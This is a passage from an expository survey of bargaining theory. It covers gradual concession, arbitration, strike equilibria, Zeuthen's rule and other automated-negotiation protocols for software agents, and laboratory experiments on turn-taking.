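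In this war of attrition, unlike in haggling, the players repeat their opening demands until one of them gives in completely. A partial concession would reveal that the player making it is not stubborn, and the other would then have little reason to settle for less than their full demand. Schelling (1956) had described this problem much earlier in *An Essay on Bargaining*. A concession brings the parties closer but also makes the one who conceded look less firm, so Schelling thought that a negotiator who gives way needs an excuse, such as a new interpretation of the original position.

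Schelling also explained how a reasonable person can become stubborn on purpose. A buyer who values a house at $20,000 could make an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. He would then rather lose the house than pay $17,000, and if the seller knows about the bet, she has to take $16,000 or find another buyer. Union leaders may do something similar when they tell their members that only an incompetent negotiator would accept a wage below $2.

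Laboratory evidence gives the reputation theory some support. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) introduced stubborn types into bargaining experiments and found that people imitated them. The effect may be weaker outside the laboratory, where people can often make a deal with someone else. In *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties*, Compte and Jehiel (2002) show that if each side would rather leave than accept the other's stubborn demand, both reveal that they are reasonable as soon as possible. For example, if a player could get $45 elsewhere, insisting that they accept $40 will only drive them away.

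### When a concession strengthens the other side

Someone who offers $40 to settle a dispute may find that an arbitrator later treats $40 as the starting point. *Gradualism in Bargaining and Contribution Games* (Compte and Jehiel, 2004) uses this risk to explain gradual concession. In its model, either party can leave the talks at any time for an outside procedure that is less efficient than an agreement, and a concession by one party raises what the other would get from that procedure. The parties therefore have to concede gradually, even though neither has private information.

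Compte and Jehiel (1995) had already worked out a simple case in *On the Role of Arbitration in Negotiations*. Two parties take turns either conceding part of what is still in dispute or calling an arbitrator, which costs each party a fixed amount c. The arbitrator divides what is still in dispute equally, and each party keeps whatever the other has already conceded. Compte and Jehiel show that no concession can exceed 4c.

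With $100 in dispute and an arbitration cost of $2 each, the limit on a single concession is $8. A party who calls the arbitrator immediately gets $50 − $2 = $48. If he concedes $10 instead, $90 remains in dispute, and the other side can secure $43 of it by calling the arbitrator. That leaves him at most $47, which is less than he would have got by calling the arbitrator himself. If he concedes $8, the other side can secure $44 of the remaining $92, which leaves him up to $48, so he loses nothing. At this pace, the parties would need at least 13 concessions to settle the whole dispute by themselves.

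In this model, the parties concede in small steps. Unexpectedly, cheaper arbitration forces them to make smaller concessions. If arbitration cost the parties 50 cents each, no concession could exceed $2.

An outside option can also change for reasons unrelated to the offers. In *Outside Option and Optimal Bargaining Dynamics* (2022), one party's alternatives change over time, which again leads to delay and gradual concessions without private information or stubborn types. Delay is not wasteful in this model, because the party benefits from exploring those alternatives. A firm may even help an employee interview elsewhere during a salary negotiation. The prospect of a better outside offer gives the employee a reason to keep negotiating, so the firm can demand more in the meantime.

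### Small steps as protection against cheating

In all of these models, an accepted offer is binding. When offers are not binding, the parties may have to proceed slowly even if they agree on the terms from the beginning. Schelling's example is a pair of donors who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does the same. Whoever gives first risks a million dollars, because the other may be tempted to keep the money. If each divides the million into a hundred gifts of $10,000 and they take turns giving, neither risks more than $10,000 at a time. A donor who cheats early also loses the gifts the other has yet to make.

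This explains why parties carry out a deal in small steps, not why negotiators change their demands gradually. Carrying out a deal in steps is closer to turn-taking, since each donor gives something up now and relies on the other to reciprocate. The explanation predicts that steps will be small where trust is low and courts cannot enforce the deal, and that parties who can enforce a contract will not divide the deal into steps.

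The argument has the same weakness as turn-taking with a known last round. Neither party has a reason to provide the final instalment, so neither has a reason to provide the one before it, and so on back to the first. One solution is to have no final instalment and to make each one smaller than the last. Suppose each instalment is worth twice as much to the recipient as it costs to provide, and is 90% of the size of the previous one. A party who pays $10 now can then expect something worth $18 in return, so a patient party will continue. Although the exchange never formally ends, the total is finite, at ten times the first instalment. In practice the instalments would eventually fall below a cent, but by then little would be at stake.

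Pitchford and Snyder (2004) apply gradual exchange to the hold-up problem, in which a seller invests in something for a particular buyer, who can then refuse to pay a fair price. If the seller invests a little at a time, the buyer has a reason to keep paying. Procurement managers have suggested that awarding work one job at a time can similarly encourage good quality without a detailed contract.

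Schelling thought small deals could also prepare the way for large ones. Once two parties have settled minor issues, each has seen that the other understands the value of keeping its word. A history of successful deals makes it safer to propose another, because the proposal no longer looks desperate. He therefore advised adversaries who hope for a major settlement to keep some minor issues open for negotiation.

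### Bargaining while the game goes on

The two kinds of alternation occur together when the parties continue to deal with each other between offers, as a union and a firm do while the old contract stays in force. *Striking for a Bargain between Two Completely Informed Agents* (Fernandez and Glazer, 1991) shows that the union may strike for several periods before agreeing with the firm, even though both are rational and know everything relevant about each other.

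For example, suppose a firm earns $100 a week per worker before wages, the old wage is $40, and δ = 0.9 for both sides. In one equilibrium, the union never strikes and the wage stays at $40. In another, the union strikes whenever the firm rejects its offer, but keeps working after rejecting the firm's offer. Rejecting the union's offer costs the firm a week's profit, so the union can open with a demand of about $72 and get it. The union is willing to lose a week's pay by striking because both sides expect the wage to stay at $40 for good if it fails to strike.

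These two equilibria can support a third, in which both sides expect a three-week strike followed by a wage of $58. If the union gives in early, they switch to the $40 equilibrium. If the firm makes an early offer, they switch to the one in which the union holds out for a high wage, and the firm has to offer at least $68. At the start, the expected settlement is worth about $42 a week to the union after discounting, slightly more than the $40 it would get by giving in early. At the firm's first turn to make an offer, waiting is worth $34 a week to the firm, compared with $32 for an early offer. So both sides wait out the strike, although both would have gained by agreeing on $58 at the start.

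Busch and Wen show that this is possible because payoffs during a disagreement can depend on how the parties have behaved. In one example, the parties bargain over $100 per period and play a Prisoner's Dilemma after each rejection. Mutual cooperation gives each of them $40, and mutual defection gives them nothing. A player who defects alone gets $60, and the other loses $20. If both always defect, the first proposer gets Rubinstein's $52.63 at δ = 0.9. In another equilibrium, player 1 cooperates after player 2 rejects an offer, even though player 2 defects. Player 2 then repays the $20 loss through a more generous next offer, which leaves a net gain of $40. Because this makes rejection more attractive to player 2, player 1 can keep only about $31.60 when making the first offer.

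Player 1 accepts a bad round in return for a concession in the negotiation. This works only if Player 1 loses less than Player 2 gains. In Busch and Wen's second example, a player who defects alone gains $90, but the cooperator loses $110. Player 2 would have to pay back more than they gained, so the only equilibrium is immediate agreement on Rubinstein's terms.

In the first example, very patient players could agree on any split that gives each more than $30. They could also cooperate forever for $40 each and never sign the agreement that would give them $50. Busch and Wen prove such results with equilibria in which each side demands everything until the two suddenly settle, but they note that the offers could instead converge gradually, as in real bargaining. The model therefore allows step-by-step concessions but does not predict them.

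Chun and colleagues object that the strategies behind the strike equilibria are hard to justify in the real world and that there are too many equilibria to make predictions. Their clearest finding is that the longest possible strike grows with the firm's profits and shrinks as the old wage rises. The results also depend on whether the two sides are equally patient. Houba and Wen (2007), in *Extreme Equilibria in a General Negotiation Model*, recount that Fernandez and Glazer's worst equilibrium for the firm is no longer an equilibrium if the firm is less patient than the union. With unequal patience, delay can even benefit both sides. An impatient firm cares most about its current profits, so both may gain by keeping a low wage for a while and agreeing on a higher one later.

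Patience can also make conflict more likely. Chun and colleagues model a union that dissolves if it loses a strike, which frees the firm from the cost of preparing for future disputes. If the union has an even chance of winning and each side spends $1 per period on preparations, a strike occurs at δ = 0.5 only if it costs each side less than $0.50. At δ = 0.9, that threshold rises to $4.50. Patience supports turn-taking when the same game repeats every round, but here the firm can end the game by winning a strike.

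A small chance that players are stubborn may reduce the number of possible outcomes. Levin describes work by Dilip Abreu and David Pearce in which players announce a complete plan for both the bargaining and the game they play between offers, and each has a small chance of being committed to that plan. Without this chance, a folk theorem applies and almost any outcome is possible. As the chance approaches zero, the players' payoffs converge on a single result, the Nash bargaining solution with a disagreement point that depends on what each side threatens to do if they fail to agree.

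## Which side should concede next, and by how much?

A programmer building a negotiating agent needs a rule for deciding in each round whether to concede and by how much. The models of delay and stubbornness mostly lack one, since their players either settle at once or hold out until one gives in completely. In the late 1980s, computer scientists who wanted independently built software agents to make deals with each other adopted a rule that the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen had proposed in 1930.

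Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1989), in *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains*, used the example of two postmen who can exchange letters before they set out to introduce the problem. A deal divides the letters between them, and its utility to each postman is the walking it saves him. If they fail to agree, each delivers his own letters and saves nothing, so the disagreement point is 0 for both.

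### The monotonic concession protocol

Zlotkin and Rosenschein's rules for such talks became known as the monotonic concession protocol. Endriss (2006), in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, states them as follows:

1. In every round, both agents propose a deal at the same time.
2. In the first round, each may propose any deal.
3. In later rounds, each agent either repeats its last proposal or concedes, which means proposing a deal that the other agent likes better than that last proposal.
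4. The agents agree as soon as one of them proposes a deal that the other likes at least as much as its own current proposal. If this is true of both proposals, a coin toss decides between them.
5. If both agents repeat themselves in the same round, the talks end and both get the disagreement point.

If the number of possible deals is finite, the talks must end, because at least one agent has to concede in every round and neither can take a concession back. Each agent can also check that the other is obeying the third rule, because it needs only its own preferences to tell whether the other's new proposal is better for it than the last one.

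The fifth rule makes refusal much more dangerous than it is with alternating offers, because a single round without movement ends the talks.

### Zeuthen's rule

Zeuthen's idea was that the side with more to lose from a breakdown should give way. Write x₁ and x₂ for the two agents' current proposals, and u₁ and u₂ for their utilities. Agent 1's willingness to risk conflict is what it would lose by accepting the other proposal, divided by what it would lose if the talks failed:

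Z₁ = (u₁(x₁) − u₁(x₂)) / u₁(x₁)

Z₂ is the same ratio for agent 2. Each agent first proposes the deal it likes best. In every later round, the agent with the lower Z concedes, and if the two are equal, both concede. The conceding agent should make the smallest concession that leaves the other agent having to concede next.

Suppose there are four possible deals:

| Deal | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Nash product |
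|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 42 |
| D | 3 | 9 | 27 |

Agent 1 opens with A and agent 2 with D. Agent 1 would lose 7 of its 10 by accepting D, so Z₁ is 0.70. Agent 2 would lose 7 of its 9 by accepting A, so Z₂ is about 0.78. Agent 1 therefore concedes and moves to B. Now Z₁ is 5/8, or about 0.63, and Z₂ is 4/9, or about 0.44, so agent 2 moves to C. Z₁ is then 2/8, or 0.25, and Z₂ is 2/7, or about 0.29, so agent 1 concedes again by accepting C.

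John Harsanyi justified the rule in 1956. Suppose agent 1 thinks agent 2 will reject its proposal with probability p, and that the talks will then fail. Insisting on its own proposal gives agent 1 an average utility of (1 − p) × u₁(x₁), while accepting agent 2's proposal gives it u₁(x₂) for certain. Insisting is better only if p is less than Z₁. In the last round of the example, agent 1 should hold out for 8 instead of taking 6 only if it thinks the risk of a breakdown is below 25%.

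This gives Z₁ a clear meaning, but agent 1 still needs to know p. The lecture slides *Bilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) list Harsanyi's further assumptions: both agents follow the same rule, each correctly estimates how likely the other is to refuse, and an agent with more to lose by accepting is at least as likely to refuse. The agents' expectations can then be consistent in only three ways: agent 1 is sure to give way, agent 2 is sure to give way, or each refuses just often enough to make the other indifferent. By Harsanyi's last assumption, agent 1 gives way when Z₁ is lower, and agent 2 gives way when Z₂ is lower.

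The argument compares holding out with accepting the other side's whole proposal, although the rule usually asks for much less. In the first round of the example, agent 1 weighs 10 against 3 and then gives up only 2. A better reason to use the rule is where it leads. Since Z₁ equals 1 − u₁(x₂)/u₁(x₁), and Z₂ has the same form, Z₁ ≤ Z₂ means that

u₂(x₁)/u₂(x₂) ≤ u₁(x₂)/u₁(x₁),

and multiplying both sides by u₁(x₁) × u₂(x₂) gives

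u₁(x₁) × u₂(x₁) ≤ u₁(x₂) × u₂(x₂).

The left side is the Nash product of agent 1's proposal and the right side is that of agent 2's, so the agent whose proposal has the lower product concedes. In the example, with products in parentheses, A (20) loses to D (27), D loses to B (40), and B loses to C (42).

If the agents propose only Pareto-efficient deals, they end up at the deal with the highest product of utilities. They start at opposite ends of the list, with this deal between them. Moving to it is always enough to make the other side concede next, so an agent that makes the smallest sufficient concession never goes past it. Two agents that consider only the risk of a breakdown therefore reach the Nash bargaining solution.

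The rule is still in use. *A Multi-Agent Consensus Protocol for Stable Software Remodularization* (2026) applies Zeuthen's logic of smallest concessions to regrouping a program's modules. Its protocol takes 1.24 seconds per step on a system with 113 modules.

### Holding firm at the last step

If deal B instead gives agent 1 a utility of 7 and agent 2 a utility of 6, B and C both have a product of utilities of 42. When agent 1 proposes B and agent 2 proposes C, both Z values are 1/7, so under Zeuthen's rule, both agents must concede. Each then proposes the deal the other just proposed, and a coin toss between the two deals gives each agent 6.5 on average.

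But if agent 1 knows that agent 2 will follow the rule, it can repeat B and get the full 7 when agent 2 concedes. Agent 2 can reason the same way, and if neither concedes, both get nothing. The rule is therefore not an equilibrium when the two sides are tied just before an agreement. In the original example there is no tie, and an agent that refused to concede on its turn would only cause a breakdown.

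The final round of a tied negotiation resembles the Battle of the Sexes, except that a coin toss picks the deal if both agents concede. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's first remedy is similar to the one-shot solution of that game, with each agent choosing at random whether to concede at the last step. In a symmetric case like this one, where the better deal is worth h to an agent and the worse one l, each concedes with probability 2l/(h + l). With payoffs of 7 and 6, the probability is 12/13. The agents then average 6.46, compared with 6.5 if they always reached a deal, and the talks fail about once in 169 times.

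The loss is larger when the payoffs are more unequal. Suppose each postman has one letter, and both letters are for the same address. One man has to make the whole trip, so he saves nothing. With l = 0, the formula gives a zero probability of conceding, so under this remedy both men walk and lose the entire gain from cooperation.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein also considered letting the agents propose lotteries at any point. The two postmen could then each propose a coin toss to decide who makes the trip, and neither would have a last concession to withhold. They proved that Zeuthen's rule is an equilibrium when such proposals are allowed.

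### Settling in one step

The one-step protocol avoids the problem without any concessions. Each agent submits one proposal, and the proposal with the higher Nash product becomes the deal, with a coin toss if they tie. An agent does best by proposing whichever deal it likes most among those with the highest product. In the original example, both agents propose C. If agent 1 proposed B, the deal would still be C, because B's product is 40 and C's is 42. In the tied version, one agent proposes B, the other proposes C, and a coin toss decides. Neither agent can do better by demanding more, because any deal it likes better than its own proposal has a lower product and would lose.

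Endriss asks in the slides why anyone would agree to use such a protocol. It imposes the Nash solution by rule, so an agent that expected to do better by haggling would have a reason to object. The protocol also leaves little purpose for the step-by-step version. In *Consenting Agents*, Rosenschein and Zlotkin accept that two sides that know everything can work out the deal with the highest product and go straight to it, and that how they get there hardly matters. Haggling also had little purpose in Rubinstein's model.

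### When the other side's preferences are private

An agent can use its own preferences to recognise a concession by the other side, but to make one it has to know something about the other side's preferences. To calculate both agents' Z values for Zeuthen's rule, it also needs the other agent's utilities for both proposals. If it has to ask for this information, the other agent may lie.

Suppose two postmen deliver letters around a loop 8 units long. The first has one letter for a house next to the post office and another for a house further round on the other side. The second has a letter for the far side of the loop. Working alone, each would have to walk 8 units. If both are honest, they toss a coin to decide who delivers everything, and each saves 4 on average. If the first man hides the letter for the nearby house, he appears to need to walk only 6. He can't reasonably be asked to walk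 8, so the second man, who has to go that far anyway, takes both declared letters. The first man then delivers the hidden letter himself, walking only 2 and saving 6.

The lie no longer benefits the first man if the agents can propose unequal lotteries. The highest product then comes from a deal in which he walks the loop with probability 3/8. When he doesn't walk it, he still has to deliver his hidden letter, so he saves 3.75 on average, slightly less than if he had been honest. This protection is specific to the example. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, its application to task oriented domains*, show that whether an agent gains by lying depends on how the costs of tasks combine and on what kinds of deal the protocol allows.

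Agents can also invent tasks. In an example from Endriss, Ann and Bob both have letters for the same two houses. Whoever goes to the nearer house saves 4 and whoever goes to the farther one saves 2, so tossing a coin to decide who goes where saves each of them 3 on average. Bob invents a letter for an address beyond the nearer house. It now makes sense for him to go that way, so he saves 4 for certain.

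### Conceding by the clock

In *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998) assumed that agents would reveal nothing about their preferences. They were designing software to help British Telecom prepare quotes for customers' networks, which involved several departments and outside firms that checked customers' credit. An agent bargaining with one of those firms over price would not know the firm's costs or deadline, or whether any price would suit both of them. The agents therefore needed tactics based on what they could observe, such as the time left and the other side's past offers.

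A time-based tactic is a schedule for moving from an opening offer to the agent's limit. For a buyer whose acceptable prices run from min to max, the offer at time t is

min + α(t) × (max − min), where α(t) = κ + (1 − κ)(t/T)^(1/β).

T is the deadline and κ sets the opening offer. A seller uses the same formula but starts at its maximum and moves down. Either side accepts as soon as the other's offer is at least as good for it as the one it is about to make.

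The number β determines the shape of the schedule. When β is below 1, the agent barely moves until the deadline is close. This is a Boulware tactic, named after a General Electric executive known for making one firm offer. When β is above 1, the agent is a "conceder" and gives up most of its range early. For a buyer who opens at $100 and is willing to pay up to $200, the schedules look like this:

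| Time used | Boulware (β = 0.2) | Steady (β = 1) | Conceder (β = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 | $110 | $163 |
| 50% | $103 | $150 | $187 |
| 90% | $159 | $190 | $198 |
| 100% | $200 | $200 | $200 |

If both sides follow schedules of this kind with the same deadline, and some price is acceptable to both, they are certain to agree, because each offers its limit at the deadline. However, neither schedule responds to what the other side does, so a Boulware agent will usually get the better deal against a conceder.

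Faratin and colleagues also designed tactics that respond to other resources. For example, an agent with many potential partners concedes slowly to each, but concedes faster the longer a negotiation lasts.

Changing a schedule during the talks can lead a party to retract part of its offer. Halfway to the deadline, the steady buyer offers $150. If it then switched to β = 0.2, the formula would give only $108 when 60% of the time had passed, $42 less than the buyer had already offered. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) identifies this problem in systems that recalculate β as market prices move, and reports that freight brokers treat such a retraction as bad faith. A retraction can still be sensible if the goods lose value. Endriss cites an argument against monotonic concessions for perishable goods, where a buyer should perhaps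 offer less as time passes.

### Copying the other side's concessions

An agent that is under no time pressure can protect itself by conceding only as much as the other side does. Sierra, Faratin and Jennings, in *A Service-Oriented Negotiation Model between Autonomous Agents* (1997), give several versions of this tactic. The proportional version is

my next offer = my last offer × (your previous offer / your latest offer).

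If a seller comes down from $200 to $180, a buyer who last offered $100 and matches the change proportionally goes up to about $111. The absolute version matches the change in dollars, so the buyer goes up to $120, sometimes with a small random adjustment to keep the two sides from getting stuck. A third version averages the seller's changes over several rounds. In all three, the agent never goes beyond its own limit.

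The proportional version favours buyers, because the same percentage is worth more at a higher price. If a buyer raises an offer by $20, from $100 to $120, a seller asking $200 who copies the change proportionally comes down by $33. Faratin and colleagues noticed this when buyers in their simulations did better than sellers for no obvious reason. The difference shrank when they removed the imitators.

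When a proportional imitator bargains with a partner who follows a schedule, the imitator's price rises by the same factor as the partner's falls. The product of the two offers therefore stays constant, which determines the only price at which they can meet. If they start at $100 and $200, that price is the square root of 20,000, about $141, and they can settle there only if both find it acceptable. Two imitators may never meet, because if each waits for the other to move, both can repeat their opening offers until someone runs out of time.

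Agents can also combine tactics. If a schedule gives an offer of $110, imitation gives $120, and the agent weights the schedule three times as heavily, it offers $112.50. The agent can change the weights during the talks, for example to make the deadline matter more as it approaches.

Faratin and colleagues tested single tactics against one another in simulated negotiations over price. When there was plenty of time, agents that conceded at a steady pace earned the most, followed by the imitators, although the researchers had expected Boulware agents to do best. Boulware agents got good prices when they made a deal, but they made far fewer deals. With short deadlines, conceders overtook the Boulware agents, but steady concession still did best. Sellers that opened with a high demand also got better prices when they had enough time.

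These rankings depend on the opponents. Steady agents did better on average than if both sides had revealed their limits and split the difference. But in a negotiation over price alone, one side's gain is the other's loss, and part of the steady agents' success came from meeting agents that conceded too quickly.

*MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (2019) describes Nice Tit-for-Tat, a later agent by Tim Baarslag and colleagues that imitates concessions while aiming for the Nash solution, the deal with the highest Nash product. To locate that deal, the agent estimates the other side's preferences from the offers it receives. If the other side has gone 40% of the way from its first offer to that deal, the agent goes 40% of the way from its own. This avoids the bias of copying percentages of a price, but it depends on how accurately the agent estimates the other side's preferences.

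### Conceding with something to fall back on

An agent may not know the other side's preferences but still have some idea of which offers it would accept. Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag (2024), in *A Negotiator's Backup Plan*, work out the best series of offers in this case for an agent that also has a fallback. In their example, Bo and Ace are choosing a restaurant. Bo's utilities and Ace's chances of accepting are as follows:

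| Offer | Bo's utility | Chance that Ace accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.9 | 20% |
| Italian | 0.5 | 40% |
| Fast food | 0.3 | 90% |

If Bo can make only one offer and gets nothing if Ace refuses, fast food is the best offer, with an expected utility of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. If Bo instead has a meal in the freezer with a utility of 0.2, sushi becomes the best offer, with an expected utility of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34, compared with 0.29 for fast food and 0.32 for Italian. Bo now loses less if Ace refuses, so a riskier offer makes sense.

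With several offers, uᵢ the utility of the i-th and aᵢ its chance of acceptance, the expected utility is

u₁a₁ + (1 − a₁)u₂a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)u₃a₃ + …,

plus the fallback multiplied by the chance that Ace refuses everything. Bo should always make the offers in order from best to worst. The order of two neighbouring offers matters only if Ace would accept either of them, and then Bo gets whichever comes first. Gradual concession is therefore optimal here, even though Bo's preferences never change.

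The fallback also affects the size of each concession. If Bo has time for two offers and no fallback, the best plan is to offer sushi and then fast food. With the meal in the freezer as a fallback, the best plan is sushi and then Italian, which is a smaller concession. When there are many deals, checking every possible series of offers would take too long. Florijn and colleagues prove that Bo can instead build the list one offer at a time, adding whichever offer raises the expected utility most and then sorting the list again.

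The proof assumes that Ace's chances of accepting an offer don't depend on Bo's earlier offers. If Ace realised that refusing sushi would soon bring an offer of fast food, Ace might refuse sushi more often, just as the bicycle buyer waits for a lower price. The method is safest against people who judge each offer on its own merits.

### Three or more parties

With more than two parties, even the meaning of a concession is unclear, because a change that pleases one may harm another. Endriss keeps the structure of the monotonic concession protocol and defines agreement as a proposal that every other agent likes at least as much as its own. He then compares seven definitions of a concession:

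| Type | The new proposal must | Do the talks always end? | Can someone always concede? | Can the others check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | be better for every other agent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weak | be better for at least one other agent | No | Yes | If they report gains |
| Pareto | be better for at least one other agent and worse for none of them | Yes | No | If they report gains and losses |
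| Utilitarian | raise the sum of the others' utilities | Yes | Yes | No |
| Egalitarian | raise the lowest utility among the others | Yes | No | No |
| Nash | raise the product of the others' utilities | Yes | Only if every deal gives everyone more than 0 | No |
| Egocentric | be worse for the agent proposing it | Yes | Yes | No |

With two agents, the first six definitions are identical, and the seventh matches them if the agents propose only Pareto-efficient deals.

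Weak concessions can go on forever. Suppose agent 1 alternates between two proposals. The first gives agent 2 a utility of 5 and agent 3 a utility of 3, and the second reverses these numbers. Each switch benefits one of the other agents, so it counts as a concession, but agent 1 never gets closer to an agreement. Under the other definitions, each concession moves the agent's proposal in one direction along a fixed ranking of the deals, so the agent can never return to an earlier proposal and, with a finite number of deals, must eventually stop conceding.

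Stricter definitions of a concession can make it impossible to concede. Suppose three agents have to decide which of them gets a single prize, and agent 1, who has been claiming it, offers it to agent 2. This does nothing for agent 3, so it isn't a strong concession. The lowest utility among the other two agents and the product of their utilities both stay at 0, so it isn't an egalitarian or a Nash concession either.

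None of the seven definitions meets all three conditions: the talks are guaranteed to end, someone can always concede, and the other agents can check that a concession is real. Utilitarian and egocentric concessions meet the first two, but the other agents would have to trust the one who claims to be conceding.

With more than two agents, Zeuthen's rule also no longer ensures that an agent whose proposal has the lowest Nash product concedes. A natural extension calculates each agent's Z from whichever of the others' proposals it likes least. Suppose agent 1's proposal gives the three agents 10, 9 and 9, agent 2's gives them 8, 10 and 5, and agent 3's gives them 8, 5 and 10. Agent 1 has a Z of 0.2 and the others have 0.5, so agent 1 must concede. But agent 1's proposal has a product of 810, compared with 400 for each of the others, and agent 1 can't make any concession that would change whose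 turn it is. The one-step protocol avoids this problem because it can pick the proposal with the highest product from any number of agents.

Most research on automated negotiation among several parties now leaves concessions to each agent's strategy. According to *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025), the most widely used procedure is an extension of alternating offers in which any agent can make a new proposal or accept the latest one.

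## Do people take turns and return concessions?

Patient fishermen can gain by taking turns at the good spot, but crowding it every day is also an equilibrium. In experiments, some pairs start taking turns within three rounds and others never do.

### Seven partners and two fishing spots

Cason and colleagues had 192 students at the University of Hong Kong play the fishing games described earlier, with spots worth 98 and 42 in one version and 120 and 20 in the other. Each student played seven matches of one version, each with a different partner. After every round, the experimenter rolled a ten-sided die in front of the players and ended the match if it showed 0. Matches lasted from one to 50 rounds, with an average of ten.

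In matches of more than four rounds, pairs took turns 40% of the time in the 98/42 game and 19% of the time in the 120/20 game. Lau and Mui's model correctly predicts that the higher degree of conflict in the 120/20 game makes turn-taking rarer. Players in pairs that did not alternate chose the good spot 93% of the time, so both usually ended up there. Once a pair had started to alternate, the pattern broke down in only 9 of 664 matches.

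Players who had taken turns with an earlier partner did much better:

| Players with earlier success at turn-taking | Turn-taking in the 98/42 game | Turn-taking in the 120/20 game |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 7% |
| One | 28% | 24% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

The bottom row covers 48 matches in the 98/42 game, and the reported rates imply only 13 in the other.

This does not show that experience makes turn-taking certain, because players gained experience by succeeding rather than by random assignment. Suppose that half of all students are always willing to alternate and the other half never are, whatever their experience. A pair then takes turns only if both members are willing, which happens a quarter of the time. But two players who have both succeeded before must both be willing, so they take turns every time.

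In that imaginary population, the overall rate would stay at 25% throughout. In the experiment, it rose between the first match and the last two, from 18% to 52% in the 98/42 game and from 4% to 24% in the 120/20 game. The same students played throughout, so fixed differences between them cannot explain the increase. Students also had no control over whether their next partner was experienced. Inexperienced students yielded more often when their partner was experienced, and this difference became clear in the fourth round. Experience therefore seems to spread turn-taking, but less than the table suggests.

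### Teaching by yielding first

A player can propose alternation without words by taking the poor spot in the first round, the good spot in the second and the poor spot again in the third. Cason and colleagues call this teaching. Yielding is a sacrifice in these games, so a partner has reason to read it as an invitation to alternate.

Pairs that learned to take turns usually did so quickly. In 57 of the 145 matches with turn-taking, one player began with this sequence and the other with its mirror image, so they alternated from the start. The median successful pair needed three rounds. The median excludes pairs that might have succeeded with more time, which must have been common because matches averaged only ten rounds.

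Experienced players did most of the teaching. When only one member of a successful pair had taken turns before, that player was the teacher in 29 of 42 cases. In the 120/20 game, experienced players with an inexperienced partner yielded in the first round almost 40% of the time, compared with about 10% for inexperienced players.

In Lau and Mui's model, one concession settles the matter, because the partner returns it in the next round. Real partners often did not. The model therefore predicts too much turn-taking in the early matches, and too little in later ones between experienced players. The following table shows average earnings per round and how often teaching worked:

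| | 98/42 game | 120/20 game |
|---|---|---|
| Each player, if both always insist | 49 | 60 |
| Teacher, when teaching succeeds | 65.3 | 65.5 |
| Teacher, when teaching fails | 48.3 | 54.2 |
| Partner, when teaching fails | 60.5 | 69.1 |
| Share of attempts that succeeded | 48% | 32% |
| Share needed for the teacher to break even | 4% | 51% |

In the 98/42 game, a failed attempt to teach lost the teacher less than one point per round, so teaching was well worth the risk. In the 120/20 game, teachers earned about 58 points per round on average, 2 fewer than if both players had always insisted. They persisted more than was in their own interest, although their partners gained.

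A slow learner can profit from a patient teacher. If the teacher keeps alternating while the partner always insists, the partner averages 73.5 in the 98/42 game and 90 in the 120/20 game, more than the 70 each player would average by taking turns. The teacher averages only 45.5 and 40, respectively. In one 98/42 match, a teacher alternated for 11 rounds while the partner stayed at the good spot, and the partner began to yield only after the teacher had apparently given up.

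Students who understood turn-taking could have tried to exploit this by pretending not to, but few did. The experienced player yielded at least once in 92% of the matches that had exactly one experienced player and did not produce turn-taking. Pretending would not have raised their earnings. In the 98/42 game, players who had experienced turn-taking earned 56 per round if they never yielded afterward and 63 if they did. In the 120/20 game, both groups earned 63.

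### Finding the pattern by accident

Pairs with more time can discover alternation on their own. Helbing and colleagues had 24 pairs choose between a freeway and a side road for 300 rounds. A driver alone on the freeway earned 300 points, while the other lost 100 on the side road. If both took the freeway, they earned nothing, and if both took the side road, they lost 200 each. The researchers told the players that everyone could average 100 points per round by varying their decisions, but not how to vary them.

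Seventeen pairs eventually settled into lasting alternation. One typical pair needed about 220 rounds. Most players seem to have discovered the pattern by chance, and a simple formula describes how long this takes. If the two players change roads in a share r₁ and r₂ of rounds, the expected wait for their first accidental exchange of turns is

T = 2/(r₁r₂).

If each player changes roads in 20% of rounds, they wait 50 rounds on average for a first exchange. If each does so in only 10%, they wait 200, so two stubborn players may never discover the benefit of taking turns. The researchers' hint raised the rate of switching by 75% over control experiments. Even after a first exchange, the alternation often did not last, because either player could earn more by staying on the freeway while the other continued to alternate.

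Luce and Raiffa's guess about alternation was therefore right for most of these pairs, but the players first competed for advantage for far longer than one would expect from introspection. Players who had learned to alternate in pairs then coordinated quickly in groups of four. Since 100 points were worth one euro cent, an offer to yield cost a player only a cent. People might experiment less if it cost more.

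### What players can see

In most experiments, players choose without seeing what the other is about to do, but drivers at a narrow bridge can watch each other approach. Hawkins and Goldstone (2016), in *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*, tested how much this matters with 284 pairs recruited online. In their game, two former partners want to avoid each other when choosing between two coffee shops, one better than the other. The better shop paid 2 cents in one version and 4 cents in another, the worse one always paid 1 cent, and both players got nothing if they met. Some pairs chose a shop at the same time. Others steered figures across a screen and could change direction when they saw where the other player was going.

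Pairs who could see each other move earned 84% of the money available, compared with about 70% for pairs who chose blind. In the 4-cent version, they also shared the better shop more evenly. On a scale where 0 means one player always got the better shop and 1 means both got it equally often, they averaged 0.69 and the blind pairs averaged 0.51. Even a score of 0.69 means one player got the better shop about 25 times and the other about 17, which is still far from even.

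These pairs may not all have taken turns. The better payoff moved between two locations at random, so players could also share it by each sticking to one location. Pairs who could see each other also had less need for a rule. In the 2-cent version, they could settle each round as it came, with one player giving way. In the 4-cent version, they followed more predictable patterns from round to round. *Disagreeing to Agree*, a plain-language account of the experiment, concludes that letting a group work through early conflict helps it develop norms such as alternation. The experiment fits this idea but did not test it directly, because it varied the stakes and what players could see, not how much they quarrelled.

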